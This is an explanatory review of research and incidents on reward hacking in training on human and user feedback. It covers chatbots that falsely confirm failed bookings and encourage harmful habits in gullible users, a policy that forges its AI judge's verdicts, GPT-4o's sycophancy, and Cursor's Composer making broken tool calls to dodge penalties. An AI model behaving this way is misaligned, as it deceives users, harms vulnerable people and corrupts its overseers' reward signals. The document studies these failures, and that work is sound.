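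Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that this has happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. But they question how large the effect is when the feedback comes from paid annotators in an ordinary pipeline.

### Later measurements

Studies from 2025 and 2026 have measured related effects, but none of the three described here repeats the comparison of human false positive rates before and after RLHF. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared a model before and after RLHF on several tests, including one called Marketplace. Evaluators gave the top rating of 5 to more than 80% of the trained model's responses, up sharply from before. On Marketplace, the model also produced more of four kinds of misleading language: empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). The experiment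 did not record how often anyone came to believe something false, so it is only indirect evidence for the pattern of rising approval and declining honesty.

Training a model on its effect on people can also make them better judges. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used people's decisions to train a model that writes explanations. The people had to tell human writing from AI writing, and their estimated accuracy was 63.7% with the trained explanations, against 55.1% with the best alternative method. It matters whether the reward depends on people being right or only on their approval, and in this task the researchers could check whether people were right because they knew who had written each text.

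An experiment with an AI judge provides the clearest recent evidence that such failures do not require missing information. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, supplied the reward by judging whether each answer was correct. This judge saw the whole problem and visible solution, and could solve about two thirds of such problems itself. The researchers kept the judge fixed and used the true answers only to measure progress.

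The policy's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and peaked at about 73%. It then fell while the reward kept rising, and the judge's verdicts matched the truth less and less. A policy trained on the true answers reached about 77%.

The policy learned to exploit the judge by using authoritative language in its solutions, declaring problems flawed and inserting comments that impersonated the judge. Impersonation appeared in about 90% of its outputs when training was 30% complete, and in almost all of them by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A weaker judge, which the researchers had prevented from reasoning at length, was exploited sooner.

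Kenton and colleagues also showed the judge two solutions at once and asked which was better, as in ordinary preference collection. The policy exploited the judge faster in this setup because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness.

These results show that a policy with full information can improve for a while and later begin to exploit its judge, so the rise to 72% on the reading task in the critics' rerun does not show what longer training would have done. But the judge here was an AI. Few people would accept a solution because it contained a forged verdict, and an evaluator who noticed one would probably become more suspicious. Confident wording and skipped steps are more likely to work on people, and the experiment did not measure how much of the decline they caused.

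## What happens when users' reactions are the reward

A user who presses thumbs up has usually just told the model what they want, what they believe and sometimes how they feel, whereas in a paid evaluation the model has no information about the person who will judge its answer. Users' reactions are still attractive as training data, because they cost the developer nothing and keep arriving as long as people use the product. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) adds that companies have a commercial interest in training on these reactions, and that doing so could adapt answers to each person.

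When users' reactions are the reward, a policy can exploit each person's mistakes with a different tactic, guided by the conversation or by notes from a memory feature. With anonymous annotators, a tactic increases the reward only if it works on average across all of them. Some annotation falls in between. The crowdworkers in Bai and colleagues' study, for example, chatted with the model, so their messages could reveal something about them.

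Reactions are also harder to interpret than an annotator's comparison, because a user sees only one answer and follows no guidelines. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one in a thousand messages from Meta's AI assistant gets a heart. With reactions this rare, a small group of users can have a large influence. If 2% of users react 20 times as often as everyone else, they supply 29% of all reactions.

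Users also rate answers to their own prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect sycophancy to be worst in that situation. The newsletter Interconnects offered the same explanation for ChatGPT's sycophancy in 2025, but neither source tested it.

### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues had language models play the users because they thought an experiment on real people would be costly and might be unethical in the situations they wanted to study. They mostly used the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 for this, and they trained the same model to be the chatbot.

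In each round, the current policy held a batch of new conversations, and a simulated user scored its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as if users had given a thumbs up, and the bottom sixteenth as if they had given a thumbs down. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated policy held the next batch of conversations. The researchers call this iterated KTO.

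Every round therefore used fresh labels, which came directly from users' ratings rather than from a reward model. Replies were selected by rank, so a reply could count as approved even if users liked it only slightly more than the rest of the batch.

There were four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

- Therapy talk: a user describes a harmful habit, such as gambling or theft, and gives high ratings to replies that encourage it.
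- Booking assistance: a user asks for a flight, a hotel room, a restaurant table or an event ticket. The booking tool always returns an error, which the user can't see.
- Action advice: a user is unsure whether to do something risky, such as start smoking. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which can raise their ratings of later replies.
- Political questions: a user asks about a topic in a way that reveals an opinion, and rewards agreement.

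The starting model had safety training and behaved well except in some cases of action advice. Within a few rounds it produced harmful replies in all four settings, and the replies became more extreme as training continued. In one therapy conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit asked whether to sell medication from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and offered advice on avoiding detection.

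Williams and colleagues were surprised that KTO overcame the safety training so quickly, because it finds better-rated replies only through the policy's own random variation. They suggest that it is good at detecting how small changes in harmless replies affect ratings. When a slightly more encouraging reply gets a better rating in one round, the next round starts from a more encouraging policy. In an earlier version of the experiment, the policy was trained to imitate only the best-rated conversations. The results were similar, but the policy learned more slowly and less reliably.

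### False bookings

The booking setting closely resembles Lang and colleagues' example of the hidden installation error. When the chatbot said the booking had failed, users tended to rate it badly. The chatbot learned to say the booking had succeeded, and users rated it well because they could see only its message.

It also learned two other ways to avoid mentioning the error. It sometimes discouraged the user from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. At other times it acted as if it had never tried to book and asked for more details.

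The lie earns a high rating only because the user rates the chatbot before discovering it. Someone who arrived at a theatre without a ticket would rate the chatbot much lower, but the simulated conversation ends long before that.

Some of these behaviors also appeared in settings the models weren't trained on. A model trained only on action advice consistently lied about bookings.

### Exploiting one user in fifty

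Every user in the booking setting had the same blind spot, but it is less plausible that every user in a therapy conversation would reward harmful encouragement. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the therapy users into an exploitable group and a group that gave high ratings to sound advice. The chatbot saw a short profile of each user, which described exploitable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

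Even when only 2% of users were exploitable, the trained model learned to encourage their harmful habits while giving the other 98% appropriate advice. The effect showed little sign of weakening as the exploitable group shrank.

The exact solution for the trained policy suggests why, because it applies separately to each request x, which here includes the user's profile. Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 3 points for the 2% of users who are exploitable and lowers it by 3 for everyone else. A policy that encouraged everyone would lose 0.98 × 3 − 0.02 × 3 = 2.88 points on average. But for a profile that marks an exploitable user, training multiplies the odds of encouragement by exp(3β). If such profiles are rarer, training has fewer examples to learn from, but it still moves towards the same policy.

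The policy can target exploitable users only if it can tell them apart from other users. If encouragement raises reward with exploitable users by as much as it lowers it with the rest, it increases expected reward only when the user is more likely than not to be exploitable. When 2% of users are exploitable, the starting odds are 1 to 49, so a clue must be more than 49 times as common among exploitable users as among the rest. A profile that describes the user as gullible can easily meet this condition, but a few lines of ordinary conversation may not.

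The researchers tested several weaker clues, with equal numbers of exploitable and other users:

- When the groups differed only in their favourite colour, red or blue, the model learned to exploit the red group. It learned this faster than it had with the word "gullible", perhaps because that word made it more careful at first.
- When there was no profile and the opening messages were hard to tell apart, the model struggled to distinguish the groups in one exchange but managed it in two.
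- When the opening messages were identical, the model had to rely on the rest of the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

The colour result shows that the policy only needs to learn which features go with high ratings, not why someone is exploitable. The last result shows that when the signs are unclear, the policy mistakes some other users for exploitable ones and gives them harmful advice too. If only 2% of users were exploitable, such weak signs would probably lead to less harmful advice, because encouraging the wrong person would reduce the average reward more.

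The researchers gave a trained model a private space to reason before replying, which it had not used during training, to see how it would justify its behaviour. When it wrote to exploitable users, its reasoning almost always described the harmful advice as good for them. In one case, another stated reason for agreeing with the user was to keep him in therapy. This is weak evidence that the model planned to manipulate anyone, because the instructions pressed it hard to state its motives, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

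### Safety data, filters and benchmarks

The researchers first tried to prevent these behaviours by adding ordinary safety data to every round. They used two public datasets of preferred and rejected answers, including the one Bai and colleagues collected. The data helped little, even when it made up 75% of the training examples. One likely reason is that it contained few situations like those in the experiment, so encouraging an exploitable user still earned the same high rating.

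They also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, screen the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. They tried four versions:

- a general instruction to detect harm
- a longer set of written principles
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with removal of anything above 2
- the general instruction, with harmful conversations used as negative examples instead of discarded

Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, it stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to talk users out of booking, which avoided the error message without an outright lie. The filter missed much of this steering, even though it had access to the failed tool calls and its instructions described hiding errors as a form of deception.

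In therapy talk and political questions, the trained model became harmful even though the filter had removed most of the clearly harmful conversations and those that remained looked much less harmful than the model's usual output. The model had apparently generalized from borderline replies that were slightly too encouraging to much worse ones that the filter would have removed from training.

Standard benchmarks often did not detect the change. The researchers tested the trained models on two sets of sycophancy questions from Sharma and colleagues and on RealToxicityPrompts, which measures how often a model completes sentences toxically. Even models trained only with exploitable users often scored about the same as before training. When 2% of therapy users were exploitable, the trained model's scores did not differ from the starting model's.

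The benchmark prompts contained none of the clues that triggered the behaviour. Even a test that sampled users at random could miss it, since a sample of 100 has a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of users. Adding safety data improved the benchmark scores without removing the harmful behaviour in therapy talk, so a developer who relied on those scores could have concluded that the problem was solved.

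### What the simulation leaves open

These results show what training can do when some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users would, because Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward them. They acknowledge that the action-advice setting is unrealistic, since risky choices in it lead to good experiences, and that a real booking tool would not fail every time. They argue that a small minority of exploitable users would still be enough for training to produce harmful replies.

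The models were also small. The main experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, and harmful behaviour also increased when the researchers repeated them with Google's Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion. A larger model might be better at recognizing exploitable users, but its safety training might also be harder to overcome. The experiments don't show which effect would be stronger.

The experiments also showed little about slow manipulation over a long conversation. The researchers tried training on conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase much beyond what they saw with one or two steps.

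They cite Wen and colleagues' study as evidence that similar effects occur with real people. That study is weaker support now than it was in 2024 because faults were later found in its training code. Evidence from deployed systems is more direct, though companies publish less detail about them.

### Hearts on Meta's assistant

Han and colleagues at Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 partly on real users' reactions. They chose the heart, or "Love" reaction, because it was clearly positive and was associated with people continuing to use the assistant. They trained a reward model on a million replies, 10% of which had hearts, to predict the chance that a reply would receive one. This reward model stayed frozen while they trained Llama.

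The predictions were useful for comparing finished models. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none directly trained to earn hearts, the average predicted score correlated at 0.95 with the change in the rate at which users gave hearts.

The researchers then trained three policies that differed only in how much weight this prediction had in their reward. The reward for all three also included helpfulness, with a weight of 0.7, and safety, with a weight of 0.3. Each policy answered about a million prompts from randomly assigned users.

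| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' comparisons, so the last row shows that users' reactions improved while the predicted judgements of annotators worsened. Han and colleagues describe helpfulness as largely maintained, which is hard to reconcile with a 16% drop. Safety scores also fell for both trained policies. Users rarely give hearts to refusals, even appropriate ones.

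The most visible change was a more cheerful tone, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. The reward model also distinguished poorly between factual and false replies. People give hearts to factual answers only if they believe them, so this signal does little to prevent answers that are pleasing but false.

The policies trained on hearts also said goodbye too often. Users tend to leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The policy with the largest weight sometimes tried to end conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly. Both policies trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

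Farewells probably account for little of the 28% gain. At the baseline rate, a million replies receive about 1,000 hearts, so the gain is about 280 more. Farewells increased by about 21,000 per million replies. If each still had double the usual chance of a heart, they would add only about 21 hearts. Most of the gain must have come from other changes, most obviously the warmer tone.

The test could not show whether people were better off. Some of the extra hearts may reflect a real improvement, since a more cheerful assistant may be better for someone who wants company. But annotators and users clearly judged the assistant by different standards, and a developer who looked only at hearts would have chosen the policy with the lowest helpfulness score.

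### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI made a similar choice with ChatGPT, on a much larger scale. On April 24 and 25, 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and supported their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is the company's fullest account of what happened.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, alongside other changes involving memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably added to the sycophancy because it can favour agreeable answers.

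A made-up example shows how individually harmless changes can combine in this way. Suppose the primary reward scores a flattering answer 1 point below a frank one, and two changes to training each move the balance 0.6 points towards flattery. With either change alone, the frank answer is ahead by 0.4. With both, the flattering answer is ahead by 0.2, so training makes flattery more common. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this.

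Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. Despite the testers' unease, OpenAI released the update because users had responded well. It later called this the wrong decision.

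The A/B tests were poor evidence on this question because they relied on the same kind of judgement as the new reward. They measured thumbs up and thumbs down, preferences between answers, and patterns of use. If users approve of flattery in the moment, a policy trained on their approval will also do well in a test of it. The expert testers were useful because they judged by a different standard.

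By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives, to reduce the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

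OpenAI also promised to change its release process. Behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, could now block a release even when A/B tests looked good. The company would also give more weight to expert testers' impressions, let some users try new versions early, and add a separate evaluation for sycophancy.

OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes a New York Times investigation, the team responsible for the model's tone had warned that this version was too sycophantic. Managers approved it anyway because users in the A/B tests came back more often. If that is right, the company knew about the problem before release and gave more weight to the A/B test results.

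The investigation also found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Not all of these can be attributed to the April update. In March, OpenAI's chief executive was already receiving messages from users about unusually intense conversations, and the version OpenAI restored had problems with sycophancy too.

The episode is good evidence that approval from users can support a harmful change, but it doesn't show how much the thumbs signal contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and did not publish a comparison of versions with and without that signal.

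### What OpenAI has reported since

In August 2025, OpenAI said that it had changed how it uses feedback and was working on better measures of long-term usefulness. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same month, describes how the company scored responses to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, much like the penalty for agreement that Shapira and colleagues proposed.

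On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons at length. In early tests with real users, sycophantic responses were 69% less common among free users of the standard model and 75% less common among paying users. But if similar scoring produced both the reward and the test results, any forms of agreement that the reward missed would also go undetected in the tests.

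In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model again to respond better to people in distress. It worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reported 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the behaviour it wanted. The standard for these responses came from clinicians' knowledge, not from whether users in distress liked them.

OpenAI kept training on users' behaviour. When GPT-5 launched, a separate router chose which model answered each request. OpenAI continuously trained the router on signals such as when users switched models and which responses they preferred, along with measured correctness. A router has less room to exploit users than a model that writes the answers, because it only chooses between models.

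Users also influenced ChatGPT's personality without an automatic reward. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5, some paying users objected, partly because they preferred its warmth, and the company restored it. OpenAI (2026) says this feedback directly shaped the personality of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Warmth is not the same as sycophancy, but a developer that responds to users' requests can still move a model towards seeking their approval, though more slowly than an automatic reward would and with people making each decision.

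### Cursor's five-hour training cycle

The fastest published example of training on live users comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with an AI model called Composer. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes the system. Cursor collects billions of tokens from people's interactions with the current version of Composer, converts their responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automated tests and releases the new version if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours.

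Cursor updates its model quickly, so nearly all the feedback comes from the version it is about to update. This reduces the risk of training too far on reactions to an older version. Users' reactions are still noisy, so each update needs a great many of them.

In an A/B test with Composer 1.5, users kept the model's edits in their code 2.28% more often and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. Responses also arrived 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these figures. The rate at which users keep edits is more informative than a thumbs up because users rely on the edits they keep, but it also counts edits with faults that nobody has noticed.

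Composer also developed two exploits. The first involved tool calls, the commands it uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, and so avoided being penalized for those failures.

Suppose a success earns 1 point, a failure loses 1 point, and a discarded example counts as 0. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a proper attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, so the model does better by making a broken call, which gets the example discarded. On a task with an 80% chance, a proper attempt earns 0.6 on average, so a broken call is worse. The exploit therefore raises the average reward only on difficult tasks, which is where Cursor found it.

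Discarding broken calls from the training data can indirectly make them more likely. When proper attempts fail, training lowers their probability. Because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 1, replies that training never penalizes can gain probability. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In the example, a broken call would then earn −1, less than a poor attempt.

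The second exploit was to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. It was harder to recognize because such questions are often useful when a request is unclear. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose points for code it didn't write, and the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the rate of edits was declining and changed the reward. Without that change, the rate would have fallen sharply. Jackson and colleagues regard each such exploit as, in effect, a bug report on the training system.

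### Gaming the record and misleading the user

Neither of Composer's exploits depended on a user believing anything false, though they may look like deception and Jackson and colleagues describe the broken calls as deliberate. Someone who asked for a change and got a broken tool call had no reason to think the task was finished, but the failure never entered the training data as a failure.

It helps to separate the reward that the training system records from the user's own judgement. If S is the recorded reward, then

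S − R* = (S − H) + (H − R*).

Signal gaming increases S − H, the gap between the recorded reward and the user's judgement. A broken tool call does this if the user would have judged it a failure but the system recorded nothing. Rater exploitation increases H − R*, the gap between the user's judgement and the true quality of the output. A false booking confirmation has this effect because the system correctly records the rating of a user who has been misled.

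One way to tell them apart is to imagine that the developer recorded every reaction completely and scored it correctly. Broken tool calls would stop earning reward, as they did when Cursor counted them as failures. False booking confirmations would still earn it, because users would still believe them. Preventing those requires giving users better information, or collecting the rating after they have found out what happened.

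The clarifying questions are a less obvious case. A needless question could mislead a user into thinking their request was unclear. But Composer gained reward by not making a risky edit, so it would have gained just as much if the user had found the question pointless, provided their annoyance did not affect the recorded reward in some other way.

The farewells on Meta's assistant don't fit neatly into either group. A heart at the end of a conversation may express approval of everything that came before, so a policy that says goodbye early is partly exploiting when users give hearts. A warm farewell may also make the user feel better about the conversation. When the policy keeps saying goodbye to someone typing gibberish, the reward model is most likely predicting a heart that the user would never give, an extrapolation error that fresh reactions could correct.

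One system can have both kinds of problem, and fixing one does not fix the other. Cursor's corrections made the recorded reward better reflect what users thought of Composer's work, but did not help users notice faults in it. Users' feedback usually reaches Cursor within an hour of an edit. If Composer wrote a route-finding program that failed only on large maps, and the user tried it on two small ones, the edit would stay in the code and count as a success.

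## Does repeated collection amplify exploitation or expose it?

Users may accept a route-finding edit that fails on large maps. A later user may then try a large map, notice the fault and reject similar edits from then on. But users may instead keep accepting such edits, and each round of training may make them more common. The outcome depends on whether raters can see the fault and on what each round of training carries over from the last.

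### When raters can see the exploit

The argument for exposure is that once a policy finds a behavior the reward model overrates, that behavior will appear in the next batch of outputs. People will then give it low ratings, and the refitted reward model will stop rewarding it.

Early evidence comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents to play nine video games without seeing the score. The agents started from expert demonstrations and then learned from comparisons of clips about 1.7 seconds long. In the fullest version, the researchers collected 500 comparisons before the main training and 6,300 during it, updating the reward model as new comparisons arrived.

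Ibarz and colleagues took the reward model from the best run on each game, froze it and trained a new agent against it from scratch. These agents never did significantly better than agents whose reward models were updated during training, even though a finished reward model should make a game easier to learn. On Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse, because they found loopholes that raised their predicted reward while their real scores collapsed. With updates, scores sometimes dropped for a while, but the researchers saw persistent exploitation only when the reward model was frozen.

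The comparisons in this test came from a program that knew the game's score, so H equaled R*. The result shows that fresh labels can remove extrapolation error, but this test could not provide evidence about evaluator error.

The most systematic study of repeated rounds in language models has the same limit. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of people, as Gao and colleagues had done. In each of four rounds, the current policy answered 1,000 instructions twice, and the large model picked the better answer to each. The researchers then fitted a new reward model, usually with 70 million parameters, and trained a 410-million-parameter policy against it for 6,000 steps. They repeated most versions of the experiment eight times.

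In the first round, the large model's score fell below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at similar divergences when each round restarted from the original policy. The gap between predicted and actual scores narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

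Pooling the comparisons from all rounds worked best, partly because the pool was four times as large by the fourth round as in the first. But fresh comparisons helped even when their number stayed the same. Reward models fitted only to the latest 1,000 comparisons did much better than those from the first round, which were also fitted to 1,000.

### What it takes to turn an exploit into a bug report

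Jackson and colleagues make a similar argument when they compare exploits to bug reports. They say that Cursor's live users want to get work done and are less forgiving than a benchmark, and that a higher reward means a better model, provided the reward captures what users want. Cursor could see the exploits they describe in its own data.

A fault that users don't notice produces no such signal, and even a fault that some of them notice can keep earning reward. In the earlier example, 80% of reviewers approve program C, which fails on large maps, and 70% approve program A, which is correct but hard to read. Although 20% of reviewers reject C, training would still favour it over A until more than 30% did.

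A single bug report can be enough to expose a fault. If only 1% of users notice it, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 users will. When that 1% reject the output, average approval falls by about one percentage point, which barely affects training, but an engineer who reads one of their complaints can reproduce the fault and fix the reward. If nobody investigates individual complaints, training can reinforce the exploit even though the feedback contains clear evidence of it.

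Some faults are visible only across many outputs. A reply can look fine by itself but be "templated", meaning that it repeats a pattern found in other replies or conversations. Nie and colleagues consistently asked annotators about templated replies, but changed their other questions as they discovered new failures. Exposing failures therefore depended partly on people deciding what annotators should look for.

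Cursor expects its agents to work on longer tasks, with users returning every few hours to judge a finished result. Jackson and colleagues expect this feedback to be less frequent but clearer. Users may notice faults in a finished program that they would miss in a single edit, but they also have more to check.

### When every output has the same flaw

Comparisons can also stop revealing a flaw once it has spread to every output. In *Alignment Tampering*, Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give good answers that mentioned "AI" and worse answers that did not. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two answers were otherwise similar, it ranked the one without "AI" higher 79% of the time.

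However, the better answers tended to mention AI. In 41% of the training pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned it, while in 0.1% only the rejected answer did. When people ranked such answers, the figures were 36% and 1.3%. The reward model learned to favour mentions of AI, and reinforcement learning raised the share of answers containing them from 19% to almost 100%.

The researchers then ran five rounds of collection. After each round, they took the best policy so far, gathered rankings of its answers to 2,560 new prompts, added the rankings to the old data and fitted a new reward model. They restarted reinforcement learning from the initial model each time. The word spread as quickly in the second and third rounds as in the first. It spread more slowly in the fourth, and in the fifth they largely suppressed it.

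Hahm and colleagues attribute this to the content of the new pairs. The best policy mentioned AI in nearly every answer, so both answers in a new pair usually contained the word, and comparing them gave no information about it. The misleading pairs from the first round also became a smaller share of the data. That share would have fallen from 41% to 14% by the fifth round if none of the new pairs were misleading.

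This may not be the full explanation. In another test, the word became more common under best-of-n when misleading pairs made up only 5% of otherwise ordinary data. The suppression also came with slower improvement in answer quality in the fifth round.

The mistake in the experiment was the reward model's, since the raters did not favour the word. But identical flaws would also be a problem when the raters are in error. If every program a policy writes fails on large maps, comparing two of them cannot teach the reward model to prefer programs that work. Including outputs from an older policy or a different model would restore the contrast, provided raters could see the difference.

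### How selection raises the false positive rate

Suppose a policy produces 100 outputs, of which 60 are right, 30 are visibly wrong and 10 are convincingly wrong. Raters approve the right and the convincingly wrong outputs and reject the rest. The policy is wrong 40% of the time, and the false positive rate is 25% because raters approve 10 of the 40 wrong outputs.

Now suppose training removes the visibly wrong outputs and changes nothing else. Of the remaining 70 outputs, about 86% are right and 14% are convincingly wrong. The error rate has fallen from 40% to 14%, but raters approve every remaining error, so the false positive rate has risen to 100% even though no output became more convincing.

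A rising false positive rate therefore does not by itself show that a policy has learned to deceive. The share of approved outputs that are wrong is more informative, and it is 10 in 70 both before and after training.

| | Right | Visibly wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approved | False positive rate | Approved outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% | 25% | 14% |
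| Visible errors removed | 86% | 0% | 14% | 100% | 100% | 14% |
| Visible errors become convincing errors | 60% | 0% | 40% | 100% | 100% | 40% |

The last row is a case of amplification, because a user who relies on an approved output is now much more likely to be misled. But it doesn't prove deception either, because training changes the odds among different answers to the same question, and for some questions a policy may have no right answer to make more likely.

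For example, suppose the policy always answers the same 60 of 100 questions correctly and the other 40 incorrectly. On those 40, three quarters of its answers are visibly wrong and a quarter are convincing. If training selects the answers that raters approve, the policy will give a convincing wrong answer to all 40, using answers it could already write before training. Accuracy stays at 60%, while the share of approved answers that are wrong rises from 14% to 40%.

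This could produce the pattern that Wen and colleagues found, in which accuracy stayed flat but false positives rose on questions the policy got wrong both before and after training. The evidence that training favours misleading raters over being right would be stronger if the trained policy gave wrong but convincing answers to questions the starting policy had answered correctly, because removing visible errors cannot produce that change.

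### Why rounds can compound

So far, selection has removed visible errors without giving convincing errors any advantage over right answers. If raters slightly prefer convincing errors, that advantage can grow each round even though the raters' bias stays the same.

How much it grows depends on which policy the drift penalty refers to. If each round measures drift from the previous round's policy, and the reward model matches the raters every time, the exact solution after k rounds is

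π_k(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp(k × β × H(x, y)).

Four rounds at β = 5 therefore have the same effect as one round at β = 20. In the earlier example, raters prefer an agreeable answer to a correction 55% of the time, and 10% of the starting model's answers are agreeable. The share of agreeable answers would rise to 23%, 45%, 69% and 86% over the four rounds. If every round instead began from the starting model, with drift measured from that model, the share would be 23% each time.

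Wolf and colleagues compared these approaches, although their simulated raters made no errors. Restarting from the original policy was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, drift accumulated, and policies that had overoptimized early were hard to recover. Their average score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. Their outputs had also become much less varied, which limited further training. Starting partway between the previous round's starting point and its trained policy gave steady improvement, but could not recover the worst runs.

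Restarting also limits how far a policy can improve over several rounds, and it doesn't remove past mistakes from the data. If raters approved an error in the first round, that approval stays in the pool and still counts in favour of the error. Suppose reviewers approve program C 80% of the time in each of the first three rounds. Before the fourth, someone warns them about large maps, and approval drops to 50%. With equal numbers of ratings per round, the pooled average is 72.5%, which is still above A's 70%. Training would continue to favour C although current reviewers clearly prefer A. Pooling worked best for Wolf and colleagues because none of their old labels were wrong in this way.

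### The policy as leader and the reward model as follower

A policy's outputs determine which examples the next reward model learns from. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this as a Stackelberg game, in which the policy moves first as the leader and the reward model responds as the follower.

Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ*(θ) the reward model's parameters after fitting to that policy's outputs. Let J be the average predicted reward minus the drift penalty. A small change in θ affects J in two ways:

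total effect of θ on J = (effect of θ with the reward model fixed) + (effect of φ* on J) × (effect of θ on φ*).

Standard training calculates only the first part. The second is the steering term, which measures how new outputs will change the reward model and how that change will affect future reward. Gauthier and colleagues show that including it is equivalent to giving each output an adjusted reward:

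adjusted reward = r̂(x, y) + g · I(x, y).

Here, I is the output's influence, meaning how far and in what direction the reward model's parameters would move if that output counted slightly more in its training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would most increase average predicted reward. The product is positive if training on the output would raise that average.

It may seem that a policy which takes account of its effect on the reward model would be more manipulative. In this theory it is usually less so, because the labels are accurate. When the reward model overrates an output, labelling that output lowers its score, so the steering term counts against it. A simplified version of the correction makes this clear:

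correction = −(r̂ − U) × s,

where U is the output's assumed true utility and s measures how strongly its predicted reward responds to training on it. Overrated outputs lose reward and underrated ones gain it.

Without the steering term, training pushes the policy toward whatever outputs the reward model currently overrates. By the time new labels correct that error, the policy may be exploiting another. Gauthier and colleagues call the result alignment collapse, a feedback loop in which repeated training leads away from true utility. They also say retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. But if the labels are accurate, each new label on an overrated output is evidence that its score should be lower, so the loop can continue only if the reward model fails to retain its corrections or makes new errors elsewhere.

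Their simulations support this reading. In one, a policy searched a ten-dimensional space for the best point while a small neural network learned to predict utility from the 50 most recent samples. The policy approached the best point and then drifted away. Widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 units to 256 largely eliminated the collapse without any correction. Keeping every past sample also brought the policy close to the best point, but increasing the memory from 1 sample to 500 did not reliably help. Collapse in this setting came from a reward model that was too small or was trained on too little of the past data, not from repetition alone.

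The researchers also tested two corrections on a 1-billion-parameter language model. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight answers, and training made the highest-scoring one more likely. One correction used the simulated rater's preferences to measure how much the reward model overrated each answer. The other, which would be more practical, estimated this from how the reward model's predictions changed between updates. Another language model then compared answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common falsehoods.

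| Compared with standard training | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction using the rater's preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Correction estimated from updates | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |

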